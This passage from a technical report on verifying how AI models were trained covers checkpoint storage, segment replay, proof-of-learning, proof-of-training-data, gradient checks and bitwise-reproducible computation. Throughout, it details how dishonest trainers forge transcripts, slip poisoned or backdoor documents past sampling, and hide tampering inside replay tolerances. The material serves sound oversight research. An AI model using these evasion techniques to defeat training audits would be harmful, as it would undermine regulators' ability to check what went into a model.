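Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimates on Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take 810 GB, so 100 snapshots take 81 TB. The optimizer data, which includes a 32-bit copy of the weights, adds 12 bytes per weight, or about 4.9 TB, so a full checkpoint takes 5.67 TB. Without the 32-bit copy, which OPEN-1B's training doesn't keep, the checkpoint would be 1.6 TB smaller. In 2020, Berghoff estimated that a checkpoint of a large network would take at most 2 GB, including the optimizer values and the hash tree. A full checkpoint of the Llama model is nearly 3,000 times as large.

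If the 405-billion-weight model trained for 100,000 steps, the main choices would be:

| What the trainer keeps | Storage | What a verifier can examine after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after every step | 81,000 TB | The model's behaviour at any step |
| Full checkpoint every 100 steps | 5,700 TB | Any state, after re-running up to 99 steps |
| Full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 570 TB | Any state, after re-running up to 999 steps |
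| Weights from the latest 100 steps | 81 TB | The model's behaviour in the last 100 steps |

Keeping everything is excessive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose the rolling window in the last row, which works if the verifier makes its demands during training. But the 81 TB covers only the weights. A verifier who wants to recompute an Adam update also needs the optimizer values, which brings the total for 100 full checkpoints to 567 TB.

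With about the same storage, the trainer could keep a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the entire run. A verifier would then re-run about 500 steps on average, or 0.5% of the training, to reach a randomly chosen state. This looks like the best choice for questions that may come up years later, provided that the rest of the record survives and the re-run is accurate enough. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing 81 TB costs about $50,000 a year. At that rate, the 570 TB for these checkpoints would cost roughly $350,000 a year, which is small compared with the $100 million they assume for the training itself.

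### SciCheck

Trainers can also save storage by letting the verifier draw segments during the run and deleting the rest as they go. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for scientific research, in which one scientist trains a model and another verifies it. The first scientist can experiment freely before posting a blueprint to a ledger that nobody can secretly rewrite. The blueprint gives the data, architecture, settings and procedure for one run, and the ledger keeps failed attempts too.

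The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, it saves the starting weights, the optimizer values, the state of any random changes to the data, the list of batches and the final weights. At the end of each epoch (one full pass through the data), it puts these records into a Merkle tree and posts the root to the ledger. It then uses randomness that becomes available only after the root is posted to select which segments to keep, and deletes the others. It therefore never stores more than one epoch plus the segments selected so far.

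The verifier checks each selected segment against the root and re-runs it. It then measures how far the result is from the segment's recorded final weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Honest re-runs can differ slightly, so the verifier sets the tolerance by repeating parts of a training run of its own. It also uses that run for a separate statistical check, comparing figures such as the size of the gradient at each step with those the trainer reported.

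Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three small networks with between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. One recognised particle collisions, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed images of handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 training runs, some honest and some not, and the verifier drew ten segments from each. The system rejected every run in which the trainer had reversed the signs of gradient values or corrupted data, even when only 10% of the values or data were affected. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of the honest cat-and-dog runs and no other honest runs.

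Invented training was harder to catch. Some trainers stopped early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered statistics from their last real epoch. When they skipped the last 10% of the steps, 31% to 47% of the runs passed, depending on the network. This fell to 2% to 4% when they skipped 30%, and to zero at 50%. Re-running the segments accounted for almost all the detections. The statistical detectors barely distinguished the invented runs from honest ones, and a trainer could always defeat them by copying the figures from a genuine run.

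Deleting the segments not drawn for re-running at the end of each epoch would reduce peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17, for example from 2,312 MB to 140 MB for the particle network with 300,000 weights. Re-running the ten drawn segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because of the verifier's reference run.

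These results don't yet show that the commitments work against a clever opponent. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger, and they drew the segments at the start of each run instead of after each epoch. This made no difference in their experiments because the simulated cheats ignored the draw, but a real cheat might use it. If the trainer knows there will be exactly ten draws and sees the tenth halfway through the run, it can safely fake the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the trainer can't predict later draws from earlier ones.

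The design also doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run, so a trainer could commit to segments from an honest run and then submit a different model. The verifier could prevent this by checking that the hash of each segment's final weights matches the hash of the next segment's starting weights, and that the last segment's final hash matches the submitted model's. This would work even for deleted segments, since it needs only the hashes.

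An epoch is the wrong unit for large language models. OPEN-1B was trained on only 89% of its data, so it never finished its first epoch, and the trainer would have had to keep every checkpoint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a version with fixed windows of steps, in which the verifier commits to a separate secret number for each window and reveals it before the trainer deletes anything. If the 405-billion-weight model used windows of 10,000 steps, with a full checkpoint every 100 steps and about ten drawn segments in total, the trainer would need roughly 640 TB of storage at the peak, compared with 5,700 TB for keeping every checkpoint.

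This kind of deletion suits process claims better than state claims. In the particle network's runs, the ten segments covered only 1.5% of the training, so anyone who later asked how the model behaved at some other point would probably have no checkpoint to test. A trainer that expects such questions should also keep checkpoints at steps it names in advance, regardless of the draw. These checkpoints need only the weights. For the 405-billion-weight model, saving them at the start and then every 10,000 steps would take only about 9 TB.

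## Re-running sampled segments

Once a trainer has committed to its checkpoints, the verifier can load one, repeat the training that followed, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This tests claims about how the model was trained far more directly than any evidence from the finished model can, but only for the segments the verifier samples.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose a run has *N* segments and *m* of them are bad, meaning that a replay would not reproduce them. After the trainer has committed to the record, the verifier picks *k* segments at random. There are C(*N*, *k*) possible samples, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*. Of these samples, C(*N* − *m*, *k*) contain only good segments. Every sample is equally likely, so the chance of catching at least one bad segment is

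1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*)

If only one segment is bad, this is simply *k*/*N*, the share of the run that the verifier replays. For the example run with 1,000 segments, the formula gives:

| Bad segments | Chance of catching at least one with 100 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.99% | 29 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 1 | 10% | 950 |

The number of replays in the first row, 29, hardly depends on the length of the run. It would also be enough for a run of a million segments if a tenth of them were bad. But a trainer who cheats in a single segment escapes detection nine times out of ten, even if the verifier repeats a tenth of the training.

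Whether these odds deter cheating depends on how large the penalty is relative to the gain. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating has a negative expected return when *p* times the penalty exceeds (1 − *p*) times the gain. With a 65% chance of detection, a penalty of a little over half the gain is enough, but with a 10% chance it has to be more than nine times the gain.

The same formula gives the risk of a false accusation. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to honest segments that fail a replay by accident. If 5 of an honest run's 1,000 segments would fail, a verifier who replays 100 has a 41% chance of selecting at least one of them. After a single failure, the verifier should therefore replay the segment again, perhaps on other hardware, before accusing anyone.

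All of this assumes that a replay reliably exposes a bad segment. If it exposes one only half the time, the chance of catching a single bad segment with 100 replays falls from 10% to 5%. Most of the research concerns this problem, because replaying even an honestly trained segment rarely gives exactly the recorded weights, and a forger can pass off false weights as the same kind of discrepancy.

### Proof-of-learning

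*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposed the scheme that later work attacks, repairs or extends. The scheme was intended mainly for ownership disputes. If a thief steals a finished model and claims to have trained it, the real trainer can produce the intermediate states, which the thief doesn't have. The scheme also lets someone who hires other people's computers check that the work was done.

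During training, the trainer logs the weights at regular intervals, the list of examples in every batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings at each step. It encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. A declared history of the data order, code, settings and checkpoints is called a training transcript. The published algorithm's checkpoints contain only the weights, so the log would also need the optimizer values for a model trained with Adam.

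The verifier then works through the transcript as follows:

1. Test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. If training began from an existing model, demand a valid transcript for that model too.
2. In each epoch, measure how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, and select the *Q* segments with the largest movements.
3. For each selected segment, check the data against the logged hashes, load the checkpoint at the start and repeat the recorded updates.
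4. Measure the distance between the replayed weights and the recorded ones. Reject the transcript if it exceeds a tolerance *δ*.
5. Accept the transcript if every selected segment passes.

The test in the first step compares the weights in each layer of the network with the declared distribution. It is quite sensitive. When Jia and colleagues tried it on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 failed on average after seven training steps and the larger ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than guessing. A thief therefore can't present stolen weights as a random start that happened to perform well.

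They select the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, whereas a forger often has to make a big jump somewhere. In one experiment, they trained a new model briefly from random weights, jumped to the "stolen" model and fine-tuned that for one epoch. Everything in this transcript was genuine except the jump, which was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models. Replaying the largest update in each epoch was enough to catch it. The run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, so a verifier who instead replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

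Choosing *δ* is harder. Jia and colleagues expressed replay errors as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently, with different starting weights and data orders. When they replayed one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.001 for ResNet-20 and 0.002 for ResNet-50. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same data order, the errors were 0.955 and 0.815, so the re-run ended up nearly as far from the original as an independently trained model would. The verifier therefore starts each replay from a recorded checkpoint and keeps it short.

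The tolerance must fall between the error of an honest replay and the distance between unrelated models, which is a wide range. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a shorter account by the same team, puts it at about a hundredth of the distance between unrelated models and recommends checking only the one or two largest steps per epoch.

### Forged transcripts that pass

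Jia and colleagues conjectured that working backwards from a finished model to a valid transcript would always take at least as much computation as training. But a forger needs only a spoofed transcript, a false history that passes the verifier's checks.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that relies on the forger being allowed to alter the training data. The forger invents a series of closely spaced checkpoints that ends at the stolen model, then changes the training examples slightly until training on them hardly moves the weights. A replay of any segment therefore ends close to the segment's starting checkpoint. The recorded endpoint is also close to that checkpoint, so the replayed and recorded endpoints agree within *δ*.

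The forger also needs starting weights that look random but lie close to the stolen model. It draws random values and puts the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the next largest where the model has its next largest, and so on. If the stolen weights are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, and the random draws are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3, it arranges the draws as 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. A test that checks only the distribution of the values can't detect this. Zhang and colleagues report that in most of their settings, the forgery took less computation than honest training and had smaller replay errors.

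Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all seven designers of proof-of-learning, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack works only if the verifier's settings are loose. In the experiments on the harder image task, the forger had used 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10% of the distance between independent models. When Fang and colleagues reduced both numbers tenfold, the attack no longer converged. The verifier sets these numbers, so it can easily block this attack. But Fang and colleagues also examined the scheme's assumptions and found other attacks that take less computation and are harder to stop.

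A forger can pass a check that uses a fixed tolerance by placing false checkpoints close together. The forger draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen model, records points along it as checkpoints, and declares a learning rate close to zero. The data can be anything. Replaying a segment at that learning rate barely moves the weights, so if consecutive checkpoints are 0.001 apart, the replay ends about 0.001 from the next checkpoint. That is well below the tolerance of 0.008 that Fang and colleagues used. The forgery passed even when the verifier replayed every segment, so a larger sample wouldn't have helped. Making each false checkpoint takes about as much computation as running the model once.

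The repair is to scale the tolerance to the size of the movement. If *g* is the recorded change in the weights and *g*′ the replayed one, Fang and colleagues suggest requiring

‖*g* − *g*′‖ < *α* · min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖)

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the change and *α* is a small constant. In the example, *g* has a length of 0.001 and *g*′ is almost zero, so the tolerance is almost zero too and the forgery fails. The rule also limits the angle between the two changes, which matters because an update in the wrong direction can undo training even if it is small. It answers this particular attack, but nobody knows the best tolerance. Honest noise varies with the machine, the software and the stage of training, and a forger can always try to stay just inside whatever limit the verifier chooses.

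**The largest updates may not represent the whole run.** A forger who knows that the verifier will replay the five largest updates in each epoch can perform five genuine updates at a high learning rate and invent the rest. When Fang and colleagues tried this, the verifier always selected the genuine updates and accepted the transcript. Choosing updates at random after the trainer has committed to the transcript solves this problem, because most of the transcript is false and a few draws should hit the false part. But random selection alone would probably miss a single jump between two genuine runs, so a verifier should replay some of the largest updates as well as a random sample.

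**A thief can't build a valid transcript with less work than training takes.** This assumption has held up better. Fang and colleagues tested whether a thief could steer a new model towards the stolen weights by reordering the training data. In their histograms, no single training example moved either a new model or a fully trained one closer to those weights. Synthetic data didn't work well either, because fitting the data and approaching the stolen weights tended to conflict. But they couldn't prove that such an attack is impossible, because that depends on open questions about how neural networks learn.

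Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, say the weakness of replay schemes is still not fixed. They divide the remaining attacks into those that manipulate the training algorithm and those that fabricate data, and argue that one test can catch both. The verifier uses part of the transcript to construct synthetic data that would make the model follow the same path, then trains new models on these data and tests them on real examples. If the transcript is genuine, the synthetic data should be realistic enough for the new models to do well.

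This keeps the training data hidden from the verifier. According to Chang and colleagues, the method withstood the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes, and worked better on larger models and more complex data. But it assigns ownership to whichever claimant's transcript gives the highest accuracy, and a regulator usually has only one transcript, with no rival to compare. A few hundred planted documents would also hardly affect the accuracy of models trained on the synthetic data.

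A more basic difference between the regulator's problem and the owner's is the cheater's motive. A thief wants to avoid the cost of training, so making forgery expensive is enough to deter them. A trainer who wants to hide forbidden data has already paid for the training, holds every genuine checkpoint, and may be willing to spend more on a convincing forgery.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) deals with this second kind of opponent. The trainer gives the verifier a full transcript, and the verifier must establish that the declared data produced the model. The method combines a rule about randomness with several low-compute tests of every segment, and the verifier replays only the segments that look suspicious.

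#### The committed seed

The trainer has to derive its random seed from the data. It hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a short number of its own choice, and hashes the result:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*dₐ*), *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the documents and *r* is the trainer's number, which lets the trainer run the same experiment with different seeds. Public random generators turn the seed *s* into the starting weights and the data order. The verifier can repeat this calculation using only the documents' hashes.

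The rule stops a trainer from designing documents that push the weights in a direction it wants, which would require knowing the weights at the step where the model trains on them. Changing a single letter of a document changes *s*, and with it the starting weights and the position of every document in the run. The trainer could try all 4.3 billion values of the 32-bit number *r*, but that is far too few compared with the number of possible orders. The rule also blocks the forgery described earlier, in which a trainer sorts documents by how well the finished model has memorized them.

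Someone might get around this method by inventing documents that push the weights the same way wherever they appear, although Choi and colleagues know of no way to do this. The method also normally requires the trainer to have all the data before training starts. If new data arrive during the run, the trainer can calculate a new seed for each large batch of documents, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data as it trains.

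#### The test for recent memory

Because a model's memory of its training text fades, Choi and colleagues can check whether a checkpoint really comes from the declared segment. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define a memory score:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*

The held-out documents, which the trainer leaves out of training, are the last ones in the shuffled order, so the trainer can't choose them to its own advantage.

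Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.20 and the loss on a declared passage is 3.15, so the passage has a score of 0.05. If its score was 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, it rose by 0.04 during the segment. The rise should be largest in the segment where the model trained on the passage, and an invented checkpoint lacks this pattern.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memory of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The same pattern appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia models and was clearer in the larger ones. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

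The verifier can refine the test to estimate how much of the declared data the trainer could have skipped. It finds the 10% of held-out passages whose scores rose least. Few of the passages used in training should have scores that rose so little. Skipped passages behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall into this range. If 2% of all declared passages fall into it, skipped passages can make up at most a fifth of the segment (2%/10%), even if they account for the entire 2%. This is only an upper limit, so a high value is a reason to replay the segment but doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything.

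#### Loss, movement and replay

The verifier also plots the loss on the held-out documents at each checkpoint and looks for sudden changes. This check takes little compute but is easy to fool. Choi and colleagues built a false transcript by training up to the fifth checkpoint and then interpolating between that checkpoint and a finished model. They chose the interpolation points so that the losses matched the expected curve perfectly. The memory test detected the forgery using only 1% of the data, because the interpolated checkpoints showed no special memorization of the segments that had supposedly produced them.

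Another plot shows how far the weights moved in each segment. When the researchers joined two separate GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, the movement jumped at the join. The memory test also revealed the join because the model after the join showed no memorization of data from the earlier segments.

Finally, the verifier replays the suspicious segments and some random ones. It divides the distance between the replayed and recorded endpoints by their average distance from the starting checkpoint. An honest replay gives a value near zero. The straight-line forgery with a near-zero learning rate gives a value of about 2, the maximum.

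The memory tests and the seed check together use about 1.3% as much computation as the training itself when the verifier samples 1% of each segment's data. Replays require additional computation, and the verifier needs hardware that can run them. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this burden but did not build it. The trainer would repeat a chosen segment and save more checkpoints within it, and the verifier would check these in the same way. They would continue until the pieces were short enough for the verifier to replay.

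#### Undeclared data

The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Choi and colleagues added data to the first, tenth or last of GPT-2's 18 segments, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data in the form of program code from GitHub. The memory test detected neither addition. But the extra training moved the weights unusually far, and re-running the segment gave weights that differed from the reported ones by clearly more than honest runs vary.

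A trainer could avoid the unusual movement by leaving out as much declared data as it adds. It would then have to pass the test for skipped data, which distinguished honest segments from segments missing only 5% of their data. It could also hide a large movement by secretly using a lower learning rate than it declared, if that didn't spoil the training. Choi and colleagues did not test this method.

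They acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments. They don't expect to detect individual copyrighted works, planted backdoors or tiny direct changes to the weights. They also don't prove that their combination of tests is secure, since a forger might combine attacks that each test would catch on its own. The scheme is therefore much better at checking whether most of the declared data produced the model than whether anything else went in.

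### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues built OVIG for the narrower case where a model's owner pays another company to do post-training (further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning). The owner already knows the starting model, data and settings, and wants to be sure the company used them.

Proof-of-learning compares the weights at the end of a segment and reduces the difference to one number. Su and colleagues object that this can hide a deliberate change. Some common operations, such as capping the size of a gradient, shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. A large change in a few places can also have little effect on a single number. Suppose an honest replay differs by 0.001 in each of a million gradient values. The length of the difference vector is then 1. If a cheater makes a thousand of the values differ by 0.01 instead, the length rises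 by only about 5%, even though the largest 0.1% of the differences are ten times as large as they should be.

OVIG therefore uses the percentiles of the differences between gradients. Before the job starts, someone runs the declared training on several types of GPU and records how much gradients from honest runs differ at each percentile, which sets the limits on acceptable differences. The differences are usually largest early in training, so a short early run is enough to calibrate these limits. The company then trains the model, keeps the evidence needed to replay each segment, and posts commitments to a blockchain. A committee replays randomly selected segments and compares its gradients with those the company claims. If any of these segments fails, the company doesn't get paid and can lose a deposit.

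Su and colleagues tested OVIG on language, vision and image-generation models with ten GPUs. With a fixed training setup, it wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. When they reused the same boundary with other data, layers, input lengths or GPUs, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055%, with a maximum of 1.1%. OVIG detected every case in which the simulated company dropped parts of a batch, reused old updates, computed at lower precision or tampered with the data.

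In a more serious test, an attacker who knew the boundary stayed inside it while pushing the model towards chosen wrong answers. This attacker never succeeded against OVIG. Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data each failed in at least one setting, and proof-of-learning failed even when the log contained every step. The attack could change the targeted answers with almost no effect on overall benchmark scores, so ordinary tests of the returned model would probably have missed it.

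Longer segments reduce storage. For the language model Qwen3, saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps took 1,996 times less storage than saving them at every step, and OVIG still stopped all the tested attacks. The checks added 14.3% to the computation, excluding the initial calibration.

These are good results, but the guarantee is limited. OVIG detects only deviations that show up in the gradients, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored values. This exclusion matters with Adam because its stored running averages feed directly into the next update. Someone who tampered with them could change the weights without changing the current gradient. The scheme also relies on an honest majority in the committee and an honestly calibrated boundary, and the committee sees the data it replays. A customer and a supplier might accept these conditions, but two rival states probably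 wouldn't.

### A few hundred documents

Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, and that this number stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. This makes sampling a weaker check on longer runs, because the poisoned share of a run shrinks as the run gets longer.

Suppose a trainer secretly adds 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each to the example run, whose batches hold 8 million tokens, like Olmo 3's. The 300,000 extra tokens would take up less than 4% of a single batch. If they all go in one batch, only one of the 1,000 segments is bad, and a verifier who replays 100 has a 10% chance of finding it. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't improve the odds, because the chance of replaying a particular step equals the share of the training that the verifier repeats. The trainer does risk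 that later training will weaken a backdoor planted in a single batch.

It could instead spread the documents over 300 segments, one in each. A sample of 100 segments would almost certainly include some of these. But a segment of 100 steps contains 800 million tokens, so the extra document makes up about one part in 800,000. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a segment, a share 40,000 times as large. Their results are no evidence that a replay with a tolerance for hardware noise would detect a single document.

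The trainer can therefore choose between a change that the verifier is unlikely to sample and one that it is unlikely to recognise. An exact, bit-for-bit replay would remove the second option, because one extra document would almost certainly change some of the final digits. If 300 of 1,000 segments were bad, a verifier who replayed nine of them at random would have a 96% chance of catching the trainer. To avoid this, the trainer would have to concentrate the documents in as few segments as possible, and a verifier who repeated a tenth of the run would then catch it only one time in ten. Poisoned documents that the trainer declared would still pass every replay.

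## Making a re-run match on different machines

An exact replay would reveal even a single undeclared document, but two machines rarely produce identical numbers, even when both run the same training correctly, because different machines round at different points in the calculation.

### Why honest replays disagree

A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 has to round the answer back to 100,000,000. The result of a calculation can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

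(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, in which each number in the result is a sum of many products. A GPU splits such a sum among many small processors and then combines their partial totals. A GPU with more processors or a different memory layout will often add the same numbers in a different order.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version, random seed and data order, with the software's deterministic settings switched on. Repeating a run on the same type of GPU gave identical results, but runs on different types diverged. A verifier with different hardware needs bitwise reproducibility, meaning that a computation gives exactly the same bits on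 every machine, and ordinary deterministic settings don't provide it.

Donaghy and colleagues had to remove several other differences before outsiders could replay Gensyn's OPEN-1B. For example, a chip can compute *a* × *b* + *c* as one fused operation, which rounds once, or as a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088, so a fused operation gives 0.0088. Separate operations round the product to 5.61 before subtracting, which gives 0.01. RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, always keeps the two operations separate.

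Chips also differ in how they treat numbers extremely close to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default, so RepOps makes every chip use zero.

Random numbers cause larger differences, because the same seed gives different sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. RepOps calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so any machine can work out, for example, the thousandth number without knowing how another machine divided up the work.

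OPEN-1B's loader keeps the data order the same on any number of GPUs by first cutting the text into one numbered sequence of passages, then assigning them to the GPUs in turn. Adding a GPU changes which GPU receives a passage, but not the training step that uses it.

The machines in a cluster then have to combine their gradients. Standard communication software chooses the order of addition to suit the cluster's size and layout. Donaghy and colleagues compared its total with a sum on a single device and found that the two agreed to about one part in 100 billion but did not match exactly.

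### How a tolerance leaves room for cheating

A verifier who can't get an exact match has to accept a replay that comes close enough, and a dishonest trainer can exploit this. Suppose the tolerance is a hundredth of the distance between two unrelated models, roughly what the original proof-of-learning paper recommended. The trainer can move the weights by slightly less than this at the end of every segment, in any direction it chooses. Each replay passes because it starts from a checkpoint that already includes the earlier shifts.

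After 100 segments, the shifts could add up to the distance between two unrelated models. Ordinary training would probably undo part of each shift, and scaling the tolerance to how far the weights move in each segment would make the shifts smaller. But an attacker would still have some room to alter the weights. In experiments by Su and colleagues, an attacker defeated proof-of-learning by keeping its deviations within the noise of honest training.

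Carefully measuring the noise in honest runs allows a tighter limit. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) objects that nobody has shown such limits to be safe against a malicious provider who hides changes within them. An exact match would remove this problem, and researchers have proposed several ways to get one.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, both parties calculate at a higher precision than the model needs and then round. In their experiments, the GPUs computed in 64 bits and rounded to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Differences between GPUs start in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

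Rounding fails to make two machines' results match when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted values. Suppose two GPUs calculate 0.12344999 and 0.12345001, and both round to four decimal places. One gets 0.1234 and the other 0.1235, so rounding makes the difference much larger. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near the halfway point, and the auditor copies those choices.

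For other values, the auditor has to ignore the trainer's rounding direction. If the trainer calculates 0.12339999, the value rounds up to 0.1234. An auditor who gets 0.12340001 should round down to the same number, but copying the trainer's "up" would give 0.1235. The log marks such values to be rounded normally.

The method gave exact matches between every pair of the three GPU types. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on full training of ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and on fine-tuning the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

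The log's main drawback is its size. For GPT-2, it took 20 MB per step after compression, less than a hundredth of the 2.78 GB needed to save the weights at each step. But each batch contained only 512 tokens, and the log grows in proportion to the data. With batches of 8 million tokens, as in the example run, it would take about 300 GB per step, or roughly 31,000 TB for all 100,000 steps, even for this small model. Nearly all of it would be unnecessary, because the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict reliably which entries the auditor will need.

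A dishonest trainer could also misuse the log. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the values for which the auditor will copy the trainer's choice. With 21 such values in a step, it could choose among 2²¹, or about two million, versions of the calculation. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every version still uses the declared data and settings. They also found that differences between GPUs changed a model less than reordering its data did. The argument is plausible, but they leave a full analysis of such attacks to future work.

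### Fixing the order of addition

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how RepOps avoids the differences without a log. In a matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a separate sum, so a GPU can calculate many sums at once without changing their values. RepOps allows this, but adds the products within each sum one after another in a fixed order.

For large matrices, this took about 35% longer than NVIDIA's own software on one type of GPU and 60% to 70% longer on another. The extra time for training a whole model varied more. A Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer to train on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the much smaller T4. A model with only 66 million weights took about 300% longer on the A100, because small matrices leave much of the chip idle when the order is fixed.

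Unlike the rounding log, a fixed order doesn't depend on hardware differences staying within the last few digits. However, the trainer has to use the special operations from the start. The 2025 version also worked on only one GPU at a time. It was limited to 32-bit numbers because chips follow a common standard less consistently at lower precision.

### Simulating the chip

Hawkeye has the auditor simulate the trainer's GPU on a CPU, so the trainer's software doesn't have to change. This is difficult because NVIDIA only partly documents how its matrix-multiplication circuits, called Tensor Cores, add and round numbers.

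Badash and colleagues worked out how the chips add numbers by feeding them carefully chosen inputs. In one test, they made the chip add 1, −1 and a very small number. The small number survives only if the chip keeps enough digits during the addition, so they reduced it until it disappeared. They found that NVIDIA's Ampere chips add eight products to a running total and then add another eight, keeping 24 binary digits. The later Hopper chips add all 16 at once and keep 25. Simulators built from these findings matched the real chips exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

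The paper reports that the same short calculation gives 0.0020 on an A100 GPU and 0 on an L40S GPU, but it also concludes that the two chip designs add in the same way. These findings seem to conflict, and an auditor would want an explanation before relying on the simulator in a dispute.

Simulation is also very slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. Badash and colleagues consider this tolerable because an auditor has to repeat a computation only once. That may be true for checking a single answer from a model, but one training step of a model like OPEN-1B would take about six months at that speed, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token.

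Badash and colleagues leave a faster version of their simulation to future work. They also have not yet combined their simulated multiplications into a full model, and other operations, such as those in attention, need more reverse engineering. If they manage this, simulation could be valuable for checking runs whose trainers made no special preparations, provided the auditor knows which chips and software the trainers used.

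### Finding the first step in dispute

Exact matching also lets two parties settle a disagreement with little extra computation. Suppose a trainer and an auditor each run the same 100,000 steps and get different final weights. They compare their hashes for step 50,000. If these match, they compare step 75,000 next, and if not, step 25,000. Each comparison halves the range, so about 17 are enough (2¹⁷ is 131,072). The search finds a step where both parties started from the same state but ended in different ones. A judge can then repeat that single step to find out who is wrong.

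If honest re-runs gave slightly different results on different machines, this search would find only the first harmless rounding difference. With exact matching, the search is a check on both the trainer and the auditor. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor has to identify the step where the trainer went wrong, and a trainer that refuses to provide a requested hash fails the audit.

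Arun and colleagues change the procedure slightly in their system, Verde, because hashes are small enough to send many at once. A client gives the same job to at least two trainers, and a referee settles any disagreement. In a run of 100,000 steps, each trainer might send 100 hashes, one for every 1,000 steps. The referee finds the first stretch where the hashes differ, and the trainers repeat only that stretch and send more hashes. The disputed stretch shrinks from 1,000 steps to 10 and then to one, so three rounds are enough, and the trainers repeat about 1% of the training.

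Even one step of a large model may be too much work for the referee, so the trainers also send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step. If they disagree about which operation to run, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks it against the hashes of the earlier operation or checkpoint it came from. The referee has to run the operation itself only if the trainers agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

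Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, but the referee accepts a false result if all are dishonest. The client also has to pay for the job at least twice, which is hard to imagine for a $100 million training run. A regulator could more realistically use the search within a sampled segment. For a segment of 100 steps, seven comparisons would find the first disputed step.

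### OPEN-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn published OPEN-1B, which extends RepOps from a single GPU to a full pre-training run on a cluster. The 1.61-billion-weight model trained on 400 billion tokens in about a month, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six machines. The run produced a hash at every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. It covered only pre-training, so it avoided reinforcement learning rollouts that nobody can replay.

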